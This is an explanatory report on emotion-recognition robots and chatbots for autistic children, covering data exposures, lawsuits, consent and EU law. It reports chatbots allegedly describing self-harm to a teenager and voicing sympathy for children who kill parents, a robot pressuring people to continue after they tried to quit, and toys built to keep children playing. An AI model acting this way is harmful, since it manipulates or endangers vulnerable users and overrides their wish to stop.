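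The service had also used conversations to write profiles of people. One described a 52-year-old customer service worker as a kind, hardworking woman who has difficulty trusting relatives and "currently feels isolated". Azdoufal searched the database for "suicide" and found passages in which users asked about death.

Azdoufal could also change what the robots said. He made the reporter's Eiliko say that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident, and later made it give sexually explicit commands. An autistic child who takes statements literally might be particularly likely to believe such a claim, though the investigation did not test this.

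The investigation established what one researcher could access, but not whether anyone with worse intentions had accessed it earlier. Other makers of talking toys have made similar mistakes. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) reports that anyone with a Gmail account could read about 50,000 chats between children and the soft toy Bondu. According to *Blumenthal and Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker*, from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, the staff of two American senators tested the robot Miko 3 and found thousands of its audio replies to children open to the public.

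### The Texas lawsuit

In December 2024, two Texas families sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the companion chatbot service Character.AI. The family of an autistic 17-year-old alleged that chatbots had described self-harm to him, and that when he complained about limits on his screen time, one chatbot replied with sympathy for children who kill their parents. They also alleged that he became isolated, lost weight and grew aggressive.

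No court decided whether the chatbots caused this harm. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle lawsuits from Texas and three other states. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the filings did not disclose the terms and that judges still had to approve the agreements. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as agreements "in principle".

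By then the company had changed its service, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The Kentucky Attorney General, who has also sued the company, complained that minors could still use other features, such as interactive stories.

If the Texas family's account is correct, better emotion recognition would not have helped. The teenager had written about what angered him, so the model did not have to infer his anger. The alleged failure was in the reply, which matched his mood instead of calming him or directing him to an adult.

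### Misreading and the wrong response

An agent may stop a game the child is enjoying if it mistakes concentration for distress, or carry on if it mistakes silent distress for calm. How much these errors matter depends on what the agent does after misreading the child, as well as how often it does so.

Let *p* be the share of alarms that are right, *B* the benefit of responding to real distress, and *C* the harm of responding when nothing is wrong. Responding does more good than harm on average if

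*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

In the earlier example, 30% of the detector's alarms were right, so *B* would have to be more than 2.3 times *C*. Ending the game probably would not meet this condition, but speaking more slowly probably would, because an unnecessary slowdown does the child almost no harm. Developers can therefore make a weak detector safer by using it to trigger only mild responses.

A common reply to the objection is that people misread autistic users too. Brewer and colleagues found this for strangers looking at still pictures, but a system should be compared with whoever would otherwise be watching the child. It is much less likely to outperform a parent who has known the child for six years than a new classroom assistant, and at home there may be nobody watching.

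People also make different mistakes, and they can notice a protest and change their response. If one program runs in a thousand homes and classifies open mouths as surprise, it will make the same mistake in all of them. Ellenberg and Krug propose a partial remedy in *Improving Inclusivity for Emotion Recognition Based on Face Tracking* (2025), a short paper about avatars in virtual reality. The software would show users what it had inferred, and let them correct it and adjust how strongly it interprets their expressions. Ellenberg and Krug did not test the idea, which also requires a user who can recognise and report the error.

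A second reply is that a robot that chose its own actions would free the therapist to watch the child instead of the controls, as Wrobel and colleagues hope. Even imperfect software could then lead to fewer misreadings overall, because the therapist would be paying closer attention. But a robot can choose its actions without inferring emotion, as the one in the 17 homes did. The time saved is therefore an argument for automation in general, and frequent false alarms would use up some of that time.

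The most serious reply is that some users cannot say they are distressed. If nobody around a minimally verbal child can read them well, a machine that noticed distress even some of the time could bring help they would not otherwise get. But the same child cannot correct a false reading, and researchers have the least evidence about how well the software works for such children. The argument therefore supports careful testing with these children more than selling them a finished product. In the meantime, a simpler tool may meet part of the need. In one activity from Dogan and colleagues' focus groups, the child describes the day with emoji cards, which need no spoken answer and let the child choose the emotion.

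### Training children to mask

Some systems, such as the robot in Silva and colleagues' experiment, reward users for showing emotion in a non-autistic way. A child who shows anger in an unusual way learns from such a robot that their expression is wrong.

Ellenberg and Krug object that there is no correct way to express emotion, and they cite research linking masking to exhaustion and threats to a person's sense of self. They argue that the system should adapt to the user. This is a good principle for emotion recognition software, because making users conform also makes their expressions a less reliable sign of what they feel. If a child smiles to earn praise, for example, the smile is weaker evidence that the child is happy.

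One defence of this training is that learning an expression is different from having to use it. An autistic adult may want to know which face other people will read as friendly before a job interview, just as a traveller learns a few phrases of a language. The adults who practised sympathetic replies with the chatbot Noora had presumably chosen to work on that skill. This defence is convincing for adults who set their own goals, but weaker for a five-year-old whose robot withholds praise until the eyebrows are low enough, and who has no way to know that the expression is optional outside the exercise.

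A robot could also teach masking without giving lessons about faces. If it stops a game for a breathing exercise whenever it detects that a child is upset, a child who wants to keep playing has a reason to hide being upset. Parents and teachers create the same incentive when they respond to distress by taking something away, but a robot might do it every time. Designers could reduce the problem by letting the child decline the break, and by checking over several weeks whether the child shows less distress to the robot but not to other people.

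### Feigned understanding and attachment

Many critics consider it deceptive for a robot that detects sadness to answer "I'm sad that you're sad", even when the detection is correct, because the robot is claiming a feeling. Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has studied people's relationships with machines for decades, argues that chatbots harm people psychologically at every stage of life (Dizikes, 2026, *Who we become when we talk to machines*). An MIT professor has also demanded that AI toys stop telling children "I love you" (Collins, 2026, *‘This use of the first person in chatbots has got to go’*).

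People can, however, love something while knowing what it is. Yang and colleagues cite research on owners who mourned discontinued robots while fully acknowledging they were artificial, and a four-year study in which 18 of 19 families kept a reading robot after the children had outgrown it. Some charged it and put it on display. This looks more like fondness for an old teddy bear than delusion. The comfort can also be real, since children who kept their robot in the trial by Meng and colleagues became less anxious.

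This reply leaves two problems. First, some users are children, and Yang and colleagues cite evidence that children are fairly sceptical of fantasy but readier to believe in new things they meet in the real world, especially when happy. A friendly robot at home fits that description. Second, a robot, unlike a teddy bear, depends on a company. Moxie's owners lost their robots because a funding round failed, and a stranger could have transformed Eiliko owners' robots.

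The strength of this objection depends largely on what being understood requires. If it requires only a suitable response, a machine can provide one, and feigned emotion is a matter of style. If it requires someone who cares, a machine that appears to care cannot provide it, and a lonely user may stop looking for it elsewhere. The trial by Meng and colleagues gives some support to this worry, because the children who gave up the robot became more interested in people. But the trial cannot separate the effect of the robot's apparent affection from the effect of the time children spent with it.

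Makers could keep most of the benefit without having the robot describe its own state. For example, the robot could respond to the child's state by saying, "You've gone quiet. Shall I call Dad?" Such plain wording may also suit autistic users who prefer direct language, which would be easy to test.

### Records of inner states

Emotion recognition turns passing states into stored data. A system that outputs one label every four seconds produces 150 labels in a ten-minute session. Families in the Southern California study kept the robot for an average of 41 days. A child who used such a system for ten minutes a day over that period would generate 6,150 labels, a far more detailed record than any therapist's notes. Many of the labels would be wrong, and a later reader could not tell which.

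A chatbot can build a similar record without labels. *AI Chatbots Are Building an 'Algorithmic Self-Portrait' of You* (Yildirim, 2026) describes how the memory functions of systems such as ChatGPT combine what users disclose into detailed profiles. Children may disclose a great deal. Dogan and colleagues cite studies in which children shared sensitive personal information with humanoid robots.

Such records can later be put up for sale, as happened in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies. The company filed for protection from its creditors on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its assets, due for auction on 1 December, included the chats of 2.1 million minors. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the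 only disclosed bidder was a company set up the day before its selection. Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., opposed the terms of the sale. Maryland's attorney general said that children had trusted the chatbots with their "deepest fears", according to Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

Keeping records can help carers find patterns. A parent might learn from several weeks of data that a child who does not speak is distressed every Tuesday before swimming. Clinicians already write down how their patients seem, and few people object. But a clinic has a professional duty to the patient that a toy company lacks. The company's records could also pass to its creditors, and a family cannot know who will hold them in five years.

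Much of this risk is avoidable. A robot that slows down when a child seems upset needs the emotion label for only a few seconds and could then delete it. A parent checking whether a child is more upset on Tuesdays needs only one number a day. If the software ran on the robot and kept only daily totals, there would be very little data to steal or buy. Makers have a reason to keep more, though, because recordings help them improve their software.

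### Holding attention and selling

The same detector can serve the user or the company. Jain and colleagues simulated a robot that steps in when a child seems to be losing interest. Stepping in is useful if the child is ten minutes into a lesson a therapist has planned. In a toy whose maker earns more the longer families subscribe, the same function would keep children playing after they had had enough. Software that recognised loneliness or boredom could offer an upgrade at that moment.

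Senators Blumenthal and Blackburn raised a related concern with Miko's maker about toys that make it hard for children to stop playing. An autistic child who struggles to switch activities may need more help to stop than other children, so a robot that is good at re-engaging them could do more harm. There seems to be no documented case of a company using an autistic person's inferred emotions to sell them something. But companies rarely publish how they decide when to show an offer, so this could easily go unnoticed.

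A maker could fairly reply that holding attention is much of the robot's purpose, since many autistic children who ignore an instructor will work with a robot, and good teachers respond when a pupil's attention drifts. Banning the detector itself would therefore be a poor solution. The conflict of interest depends on who decides when the session ends. A robot can use the same software without that conflict if it stops at a time set by the child, parent or therapist and does not try to re-engage a child who is leaving. Parents can check this at home by watching what the robot does when the child walks away.

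### If recognition were perfect

Suppose that an agent always knew exactly what its user felt. Only part of the case against it would disappear:

| Objection | With perfect recognition |
|---|---|
| Misreading and the wrong response | No misreadings, but wrong responses would continue |
| Training children to mask | No need to copy a standard expression, but still a reason to hide distress |
| Feigned understanding and attachment | Would remain, and the pretence would be more convincing |
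| Records of inner states | Would be worse, because every entry would be true |
| Holding attention and selling | Would be worse, because the timing would be better |

Knowing what someone feels is not enough to decide how to respond. A child who is frightened of losing a game may want to stop, or may badly want to finish and win. A therapist decides using knowledge of the child, the aim of the session and what happened last time, and an agent would need the same knowledge to decide equally well.

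Perfect emotion recognition would also create a privacy problem that today's systems hardly pose. Many autistic people mask to avoid bullying or to keep a job, and others prefer to keep a bad mood to themselves. A system that could always detect the emotions behind a mask would remove that protection, and its reports could reach a parent, a teacher or an employer. People with expressive faces have always had less of this privacy, but they can usually see who is looking at them.

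Ellenberg and Krug argue that users should be able to control which personal data the software uses and to turn recognition off. These controls would restore much of the lost privacy for people who can use them, provided that nobody treats turning recognition off as a sign that something is wrong. A child who cannot use the controls would have to rely on an adult noticing that they want recognition off.

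## Consent, assent and refusal

When a child cannot switch off emotion recognition, adults give permission at the start and must notice later if the child wants to stop.

### The conditions for valid consent

Research and medical ethics generally require that a person who consents has the relevant information, understands it, chooses freely and can withdraw. Doctors and researchers usually ask for consent to a defined event, such as an operation. But some agents infer emotions continuously, so a parent who agrees while picturing a counting game has also agreed to let the agent analyze their child's meltdown three weeks later.

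A family deciding about a robot needs to know what it records, what it infers, how often it is wrong about people like their child, and who sees the results. The makers of the commercial agents described earlier do not appear to have published that error rate. The family can still accept an unknown risk, as volunteers in an early drug trial do, if the maker admits that it is unknown.

People can be given information and still not understand what they are consenting to. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising that surgeons will take out a whole organ. A phrase such as "adapts to your child's mood" could mislead a parent in the same way if the robot also stores an emotion label every few seconds.

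Consent is hardly free if refusing has serious consequences. Berzuk and colleagues describe a parent who accepts a company's terms for a therapy robot because the child needs help and the terms are not negotiable. This is a contract of adhesion, and courts seldom interfere even when the terms are bad. Makers could remove much of the pressure by offering the same games without emotion recognition. The EMBOA project similarly let parents agree to their child taking part without agreeing to the child being recorded on video.

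Withdrawing consent has to cover stored inferences as well as future ones, because switching off the camera only prevents new ones. A software update can also add a type of inference that the family never considered, so the maker should ask for consent again before enabling it.

### Adults who decide, adults who need support, and children

Autism does not by itself make anyone unable to consent. An autistic adult who chooses a chatbot that infers moods needs the same information as anyone else, plus whatever the maker knows about the chatbot's errors with autistic people. A parent or support worker has no right to decide for that adult. The same applies to adults with alexithymia, who struggle to name their feelings but can still decide whether they want a machine to infer them.

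Some adults can decide once someone has explained the question in pictures or short sentences and given them time. That person helps with the decision but does not make it. The ability to decide also varies with the question. A man may know whether he wants to wear a wristband today but not understand what it means to license his recordings to a company. He should decide about the wristband himself, even if someone else has to decide about the licence.

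Researchers get little guidance on how to provide such support. American rules on research with people require "additional safeguards" for participants vulnerable to coercion but, The Transmitter reports, do not specify what these should be. A cautious researcher can avoid the problem by excluding people who need support, but then the evidence about systems intended for these people does not include them.

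Another person gives proxy consent when the user is a child or an adult who cannot make a particular decision. A proxy should choose what the user would want, as far as anyone can tell. Parents usually know this best, but they also have interests of their own. A robot that keeps a child busy gives the parents a rest, and its mood reports may reassure them even when the child would prefer not to have a camera in the room.

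For this reason, researchers also seek the user's own agreement, called assent. An easy-text report on research from the University of East Anglia (2021) defines assent as "To show agreement" and dissent as "To show disagreement". Both definitions allow for people who do not speak. Carleton University's *Consent and Assent* requires researchers to obtain assent as well as the parent's or guardian's permission. If the participant objects, the research ends, and nobody may punish or scold them.

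A signed permission form and a child's initial assent are not enough for a whole session. Mills and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond yes or no*, describe assent as a process in which researchers keep checking a child's comfort and understanding and watch for the many forms that dissent can take.

A child can sit still without assenting. In *Defining and applying assent and assent withdrawal procedures*, a presentation from the British charity BeyondAutism, Beadle and Tirella (2023) point out that people seldom teach or promote choice-making. A child who has rarely had a choice may sit through a session they dislike because they do not know they can leave.

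Beadle and Tirella also write that staff are reluctant to honour every refusal because they worry that the person may endanger their health or safety, or miss out on skills they need to live independently. These worries justify overriding a child who refuses to hold hands beside a busy road. A robot game is rarely that important, and a therapist can teach the same skill another day or without the robot. Emotion recognition is even easier to give up, because the lesson can continue without it.

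### Can informed consent protect people from social robots?

Berzuk and colleagues argue that it cannot do so by itself. They observe that people, even infants, react to lifelike movement and faces as signs of a living being, and that designers build on this reaction. A robot that tracks a face seems to be paying attention, and one that smiles seems friendly, though it has no such inner state. A robot's appearance may also conceal its abilities. For example, it can close its eyes while a camera elsewhere on its body keeps recording.

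Users form a false picture of what they are interacting with, and an explanation may not correct it. Berzuk and colleagues compare this to the way people become attached to film characters they know do not exist. They conclude that a user can be fully informed and still be unable to act on the information.

They add that a robot can influence the decision itself. In one experiment they cite, a robot asked people to do menial tasks after researchers had told them they could quit at any time. When people tried to quit, the robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some said they did not think the robot could respond to an objection. In another, people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when it matched its script to their cultural background.

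The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Berzuk and colleagues themselves cite the obedience experiment as an example of staged research that uses robot behaviour not feasible in real life. Both experiments also concern people facing a robot, and a parent reading a consent form at home is not under that pressure. The parent lacks information and cannot change the terms, and makers could fix both problems.

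The argument is much stronger for a child's continuing assent. A robot that says "Don't go yet!" whenever a child stands up may get the child to sit down again, and an observer could mistake this for willingness. Software that detects fading interest would help the robot time such appeals better. Assent that the robot elicits should therefore not count. A person should ask whether the child wants to continue, preferably while the robot is silent.

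Berzuk and colleagues use a NAO robot for autistic children as their running example, based on a study of one boy in a session of about 15 minutes. They write, without citing evidence, that autistic children will "almost certainly" be more open to the robot's influence. The EMBOA project offers a little support. Erol Barkana and colleagues report that therapists in Poland found non-autistic children reluctant to play with Kaspar, unlike the autistic children. But a child who likes a robot won't necessarily obey it, and several autistic children in the project managed to refuse Kaspar.

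Berzuk and colleagues ask designers to bring a robot's apparent abilities closer to its real ones, and to avoid designs that undermine the user's decision about whether to interact. For emotion recognition, this could mean that closing the robot's eyes turns off every camera, and that the robot says goodbye once and lets the child leave. Berzuk and colleagues do not go as far as saying that a robot's charm invalidates consent. That position would harm the people it is meant to protect, because someone else would have to decide for an autistic adult whether to buy a robot.

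They also compare robot makers to bars, which Canadian courts have held responsible for the safety of drunk customers. The comparison is apt because customers remain free to drink even though the bar has this responsibility. Similarly, a parent can consent to a robot in the house, but certain practices, such as hidden recording, remain unacceptable whatever the parent has signed.

### How EMBOA handled refusal

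Parents in the EMBOA project gave written consent, and an ethics board in Gdańsk approved the plan. The plan's main rule was that nobody would force a child to interact with Kaspar and that any child could leave at any time. The ethics statement describes no separate procedure for asking the children, so their assent consisted of their behaviour during the sessions.

Some children showed their dissent by covering their ears, even after staff had adjusted the volume. Others tried to hit the robot or damage its keypad, or became angry and wanted to leave. Therapists encouraged these children to continue but let them leave. Wrobel and colleagues report that staff also shortened sessions or skipped games when a child showed distress, anger or shyness, although the plan called for all six games.

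In 11% of sessions, the child refused the wristband and the session went ahead without it. The project's most useful lesson about consent is that a child could refuse one sensor and still play the game.

Two details are harder to reconcile with the rule. Staff sometimes covered the wristband with a coloured bandanna to reduce the child's discomfort. This is kind if the child disliked the look or feel of the device, but if the child did not want to wear it at all, the bandanna hides the thing they refused. The project also later advised against showing a child how to switch the wristband off. This protects the data by withholding the simplest way to refuse from the child, who may need it most.

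### Using the software to detect refusal

If emotion recognition is used to notice when a child who does not speak wants to stop, the child's refusal depends on the accuracy of the system they may be refusing. If the software mistakes distress for happiness, it also mistakes refusal for agreement, and the log will record the child as happy, with no objection.

Refusal tends to interrupt the data, because children who want to stop turn away or pull off the wristband. Software that skips the gap in the data will leave the refusal out of its results. If it instead keeps the last label until it detects a face again, it may report that the child was happy throughout.

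Emotion recognition software can still help if its output is used only as an extra sign of refusal, never as a reason to dismiss one. Suppose that an adult notices 80% of a child's refusals and the software detects 50%. If either is enough to pause the game, at least 80% of refusals will lead to a pause, but if both are required, at most 50% will. An adult who sees a child turn away but carries on because the screen shows "happy" is requiring both, probably without realising it.

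Pausing on either sign will also cause more unnecessary pauses, so a pause should be brief and lead to a question rather than end the session.

Adults can also mistake a refusal for a symptom. In the Nottingham school recordings, Turabee and colleagues treated a child's request to stop playing as a possible sign of an approaching meltdown. They paused sessions when a child began to have sensory difficulties. But if a classroom system alerted staff to "dysregulation" whenever a child asked to stop, staff might try to calm the child instead of ending the game.

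### A six-year-old turns away

A six-year-old boy who speaks only a few words might turn to face the wall ten minutes into a copying game with a robot at a clinic, while the therapist's screen shows "happy". The camera may have caught a smile just before he turned, the smile may have been nervous, or he may be happy and looking at a patch of sunlight. The therapist cannot tell which from the label.

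If an autistic boy turns away from the robot for a few seconds, it should pause, whatever emotion label the software assigns. The therapist then decides what the turn means, using a short list of the boy's own signs that his parents helped write before the first session. The list might include humming while facing away when he needs a rest, and covering his ears or going to the door when he wants to leave.

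If it is unclear whether the boy wants to continue, the therapist can hold out two picture cards, one for "more" and one for "finished", and wait. If he reaches for "more", the game resumes. If he pushes the cards away, chooses "finished" or does not respond within, say, half a minute, the session ends. The session should also end if his mother thinks he wants to stop and the therapist disagrees, because losing part of a game harms him less than learning that refusing is useless.

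Autistic children often look away while listening, so a boy who turns away may not want to stop. The pause and the cards allow for this, since he can choose "more" if he was only listening. He may also turn away more often once he learns that it stops the game, but this is hardly a problem. For a child with few words, learning a reliable way to ask for a break is more useful than learning to copy a robot's arm movements.

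The record should describe what people saw and did: he faced the wall for 20 seconds and pushed away the "more" card, and the therapist ended the session at his request. It should not describe him as non-compliant. The label "happy" should either be deleted or kept with a note that his behaviour contradicted it, since a later reader would otherwise conclude that he was enjoying himself when he asked to leave. Such contradictions are useful to developers, who should receive them only if his parents have agreed to that use.

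At home there may be no therapist, and a parent may be in the next room, so the robot should end the game itself if the boy does not come back, and it should not call after him.

### Other people in the room

A sensor set up for one child also records other people. In the Californian homes, siblings joined in, and parents, therapists and equipment operators were in EMBOA's rooms with the child. If a friend visits, the friend's parents have not consented to the recording. Staff cannot easily refuse if their employer asks them to wear a wristband that records their pulse.

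Excluding bystanders from the analysis is difficult because the software must tell them apart from the user, which usually means storing a pattern of someone's face or voice. A simpler rule is to suspend emotion recognition whenever a second person comes into view, but this would rule out many useful sessions with a parent present. Clinics might therefore prefer to ask everyone who regularly attends for consent and suspend emotion recognition only when visitors are present. A light that shows when the sensors are on would help visitors under either rule, but seeing it would not amount to consent.

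### What happens to the recordings

Recordings of autistic children are scarce, so researchers have good reason to reuse them. Kiejdo and colleagues trained their models on EMBOA recordings, which meant they did not have to use sensors on another group of children. They also cite a separate test of face-analysis networks on the same data. EMBOA labelled each child's data with a random code, kept it on protected local servers and shared it only with project staff.

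Such reuse is close to what the parents agreed to. But "research" on a consent form could also cover software that screens children for autism, or a company's product. Parents should be able to accept one use and decline another. The GuessWhat? game app lets parents decide after each session whether to share the video, according to *Ensemble Modeling of Multiple Physical Indicators to Dynamically Phenotype Autism Spectrum Disorder*. Deciding then is better than giving permission in advance because the parents know what the video shows. An older child could watch it and help decide.

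Turabee and colleagues kept their videos private but published the face and body points they had extracted on Kaggle, a public website for machine-learning data. Their claim that nobody could link the points to an individual is probably too confident, because anyone with a photograph of a child could compute the same kind of face points from it. Whether a match would be reliable is untested, but researchers should tell parents about the possibility before asking for consent.

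Deleting a recording does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. In Rudovic and colleagues' personalised network, deleting one child's branch would remove the layers fitted to that child alone, but the shared layers underneath were trained on data from all 35 children. The sure way to remove a child's influence is to retrain the model without that child's data.

Retraining the small models common in this field might take hours, so a laboratory has little excuse for refusing to do it when a family withdraws. The maker of a large language model will not retrain it when one family withdraws, so it should ask for separate permission before training on a child's conversations and tell parents plainly that this step is hard to reverse. Researchers also cannot recall a published dataset once strangers have copied it.

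### Photographs taken from the web

The most widely used pictures of autistic children came from families who probably never agreed to any research. In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded children's photographs from websites about autism and put them on Kaggle, according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*. The collection contained more than 2,900 faces, half labelled autistic. *Improved Transfer-Learning-Based Facial Recognition Framework to Detect Autistic Children*, a 2021 paper by Akter, Ali and colleagues that used the pictures, reports that some came from Facebook pages. The journal *Brain Sciences* marked the paper as retracted in October 2026.

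When a Kaggle user asked about consent, Piosenka answered that the pictures were public and that he was trying to help autistic children. But a mother who posts a picture for other parents has not agreed to its use in research. The labels are also unreliable, because nobody can check the diagnosis of an unidentified child. The missing permission and the unreliable labels are separate problems, and fixing one would not fix the other.

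Most of the resulting papers tried to detect autism, not emotions, but at least two were closer to this topic. In December 2025 *PLOS One* retracted a paper by Güngör, Sarman and Tuncay on detecting autistic children's emotions. The editors wrote in their *Retraction* (2025) that nobody had validated the diagnoses and that it was unclear whether guardians had agreed to the use of the children's pictures. Güngör, Sarman and Tuncay disagreed with the decision and replied that they had followed standard practice in computer science. They may well be right, in which case the problem extends beyond this paper.

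*Frontiers in Robotics and AI* retracted a 2022 paper on robot-assisted therapy. According to the journal's *Retraction* (2026), there was no documented consent from the children or their parents. The paper's authors accepted the decision. A paper in *Healthcare Technology Letters* had printed some of the children's faces. The publisher blacked them out when it issued a *RETRACTION* (2026).

Springer Nature identified 38 publications to retract and had retracted nearly all of them by March 2026, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted*. The engineering institute IEEE attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, but dozens of papers from other publishers had no notice.

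Retracting a paper does not take its pictures out of circulation. Kaggle had removed the collection by May 2022, but Piosenka then shared it through Google Drive. Other users uploaded what appeared to be copies to Kaggle, which disappeared after The Transmitter asked about them. *AI-driven neuroanalytic modeling for mental health*, published in 2026, uses a set of 2,936 pictures that appears to be the same collection.

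The origins of newer emotion-labelled datasets are not always clear. *Facial Emotion Recognition Dataset for Children with Autism* (Mahmoud, 2025) describes an improved version of "an existing" set of autistic children's faces without identifying that set or mentioning consent. Mahmoud made ten altered copies of each picture, so a parent who wanted a photograph removed would need the copies removed too. *ASD-FER* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,779 labelled faces, but its abstract does not give their source. The families may have consented in both cases. Anyone planning to train a therapy robot on such a dataset should find out first, and should choose another if its creators cannot answer.

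### Comparing the remedies

No study with autistic users appears to have compared the proposed remedies, so the table is based on reasoning and on the experience of the projects above.

| Remedy | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarisation sessions | Understanding and willingness | Can wear down a refusal as well as a fear |
| Accessible explanations | Information and understanding | Storage and inference are hard to picture |
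| A stop signal the user chooses | Withdrawal | Useless unless everyone honours it |
| Recognition off by default | Free choice | Someone else may switch it on |
| Processing on the device | Control over copies and reuse | Does not prevent misreading |

Familiarisation helped some children in the EMBOA project who were wary of the room or the robot. But a child who has overcome a fear is hard to distinguish from one who has given up objecting. Staff can reduce this doubt by offering an attractive alternative at each visit, so that the child does not have to choose between the robot and nothing.

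Turabee and colleagues introduced their games with flashcards and explained the rules, but many pupils still struggled to understand what to do. Stored inferences about a child's emotions are much harder to explain than a game. A demonstration may work better, in which the child makes a face, sees a word appear on a screen and presses a button to make it vanish. This does not explain what a company might do with the data, which remains a matter for the parents.

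A stop signal is the most useful of these remedies for a child who does not speak, as long as no one has to infer the child's feelings to detect it. A large button, a picture card or a key on Kaspar's keypad would work. A gesture that the camera has to recognise would again rely on the software to detect refusal. The child should choose the signal and practise it while calm, and adults should honour it every time, even when the child is testing it.

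Processing data on the device limits what can be leaked or sold, but it does not replace consent, because a child who does not want a machine to judge their mood has the same objection wherever the processing happens.

Turning emotion recognition off by default has little downside while its benefits remain unproven. The setting should return to "off" at the start of each session, so whoever switches it on has to decide again each time, with the child present.

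## The law on reading emotions

The European Union regulates emotion recognition more directly than the other jurisdictions described here. Since February 2025 it has banned most emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, but the ban does not cover a chatbot that infers feelings from typed words. American, British and Japanese law covers emotion recognition mainly through rules on personal data, children and chatbots.

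### What counts as emotion recognition in EU law

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from the technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. The EU's data protection law counts such data as biometric only if they can identify someone, but the AI Act does not require this, so a pulse reading can count even if it cannot identify the child it came from.

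The *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, apply this definition to examples but do not bind the courts. Under the guidelines, software counts as emotion recognition if it infers from a smile that a person is happy, but not if it only detects the smile. Detecting pain or fatigue does not count, because these are physical states. Wrobel and colleagues advise researchers to report "smile" instead of "happiness" for scientific reasons, and this choice could also determine whether the Act's rules on emotion recognition apply.

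A maker cannot avoid these rules by calling the output "engagement". The Commission's examples of banned emotion recognition in schools include software that infers students' interest and attention. Eye tracking that only records where a student looks is not emotion recognition.

The limit to biometric data matters most for chatbots. The definition covers software that infers a mood from someone's typing rhythm, but not software that infers it from their written words. If an autistic adult sent the same message to two companion chatbots, and only one also analysed the keystrokes for mood, only that one would be an emotion recognition system.

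The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that a language-based companion may count as an emotion recognition system if its maker intends it to infer emotions from voice or video calls. The EU AI Act judges a system's purpose partly by its maker's advertising, so OpenAI's 2024 statement that ChatGPT's voice mode "senses and responds to your emotions" would be relevant evidence. A similar product from a company that made no such claim might fall outside the definition. A watch that infers mood from heart rate counts even if it shows the result only to its wearer.

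### The ban in schools and workplaces

Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban covers public and private institutions, students of any age and online teaching. A family may use a language-learning app with emotion recognition at home, but a school may not require its pupils to use it.

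The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Safety means protecting life and health, not property. Any use must be strictly necessary, and the school or employer may not reuse the data for another purpose. Systems that monitor general wellbeing or detect depression or burnout do not qualify.

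The Commission's guidelines give an example of a permitted medical use in which emotion recognition may "assist employees or students with autism". A footnote explains that such systems could help people understand their colleagues' emotions. The Commission therefore seems to have in mind software that reads other people's emotions for an autistic person, rather than a robot that infers an autistic pupil's own feelings. A robot maker could argue that the main text covers both, but would still need to show a medical purpose and a CE mark.

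The CE requirement is also a problem for the aid that the Commission apparently wants to allow. An app that names a classmate's expression is closer to a hearing loop than to a treatment, and its maker may never have sought approval for it as a medical device. The guidelines do not explain how the autism example and the CE requirement fit together. A pupil who brings the app from home may be in a better position, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but using it in class may not count as purely personal.

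### High-risk rules and the new timetable

The Act classes emotion recognition that falls outside the ban as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must assess risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, its performance for the specific groups it is meant to serve. For a robot sold for autistic children, this would mean stating its error rate with those children, which makers do not appear to have published.

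These duties are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review, they were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

| Rule | Date from which it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban in schools and workplaces | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people | 2 August 2026 |
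| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

A robot that is both a medical device and an emotion recognition system falls under two of these dates, and on a plain reading the earlier one applies. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design later changes significantly or they are intended for public authorities. Families could therefore use a robot launched in 2027 for years without its maker having to declare its accuracy.

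### The duty to inform

Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to inform the people exposed to it, including children, no later than their first exposure. The European Commission (2026) says in its transparency guidelines that the notice may be written, spoken or an icon, depending on the recipient. Its example is a message before a computer game telling players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. The duty also applies to software that analyses recordings later. The notice does not have to explain why the organisation wants to know people's feelings, and the duty does not give anyone a right to refuse.

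Parents who use a robot privately do not have this duty. The robot's maker must still ensure that the child learns that the robot is an AI system, unless this is obvious, and the notice must suit children with disabilities. The European Commission lists humanoid robots and robotic pets among the products covered. But a child who is told only that a robot uses AI does not learn that it also infers feelings. A maker that runs the inference on its own servers could arguably count as an organisation using the system, and would then owe the family the fuller notice. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

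### Health data and children's data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data from typed chatbot messages as well as from faces. It gives special protection to health data, and to biometric data used to identify someone. A face scan that only estimates mood may not meet that condition. But an autism diagnosis is health data, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the special protection extends to data from which sensitive facts can be inferred. An account with a robot sold for autism therapy could therefore reveal a diagnosis even if nobody entered one.

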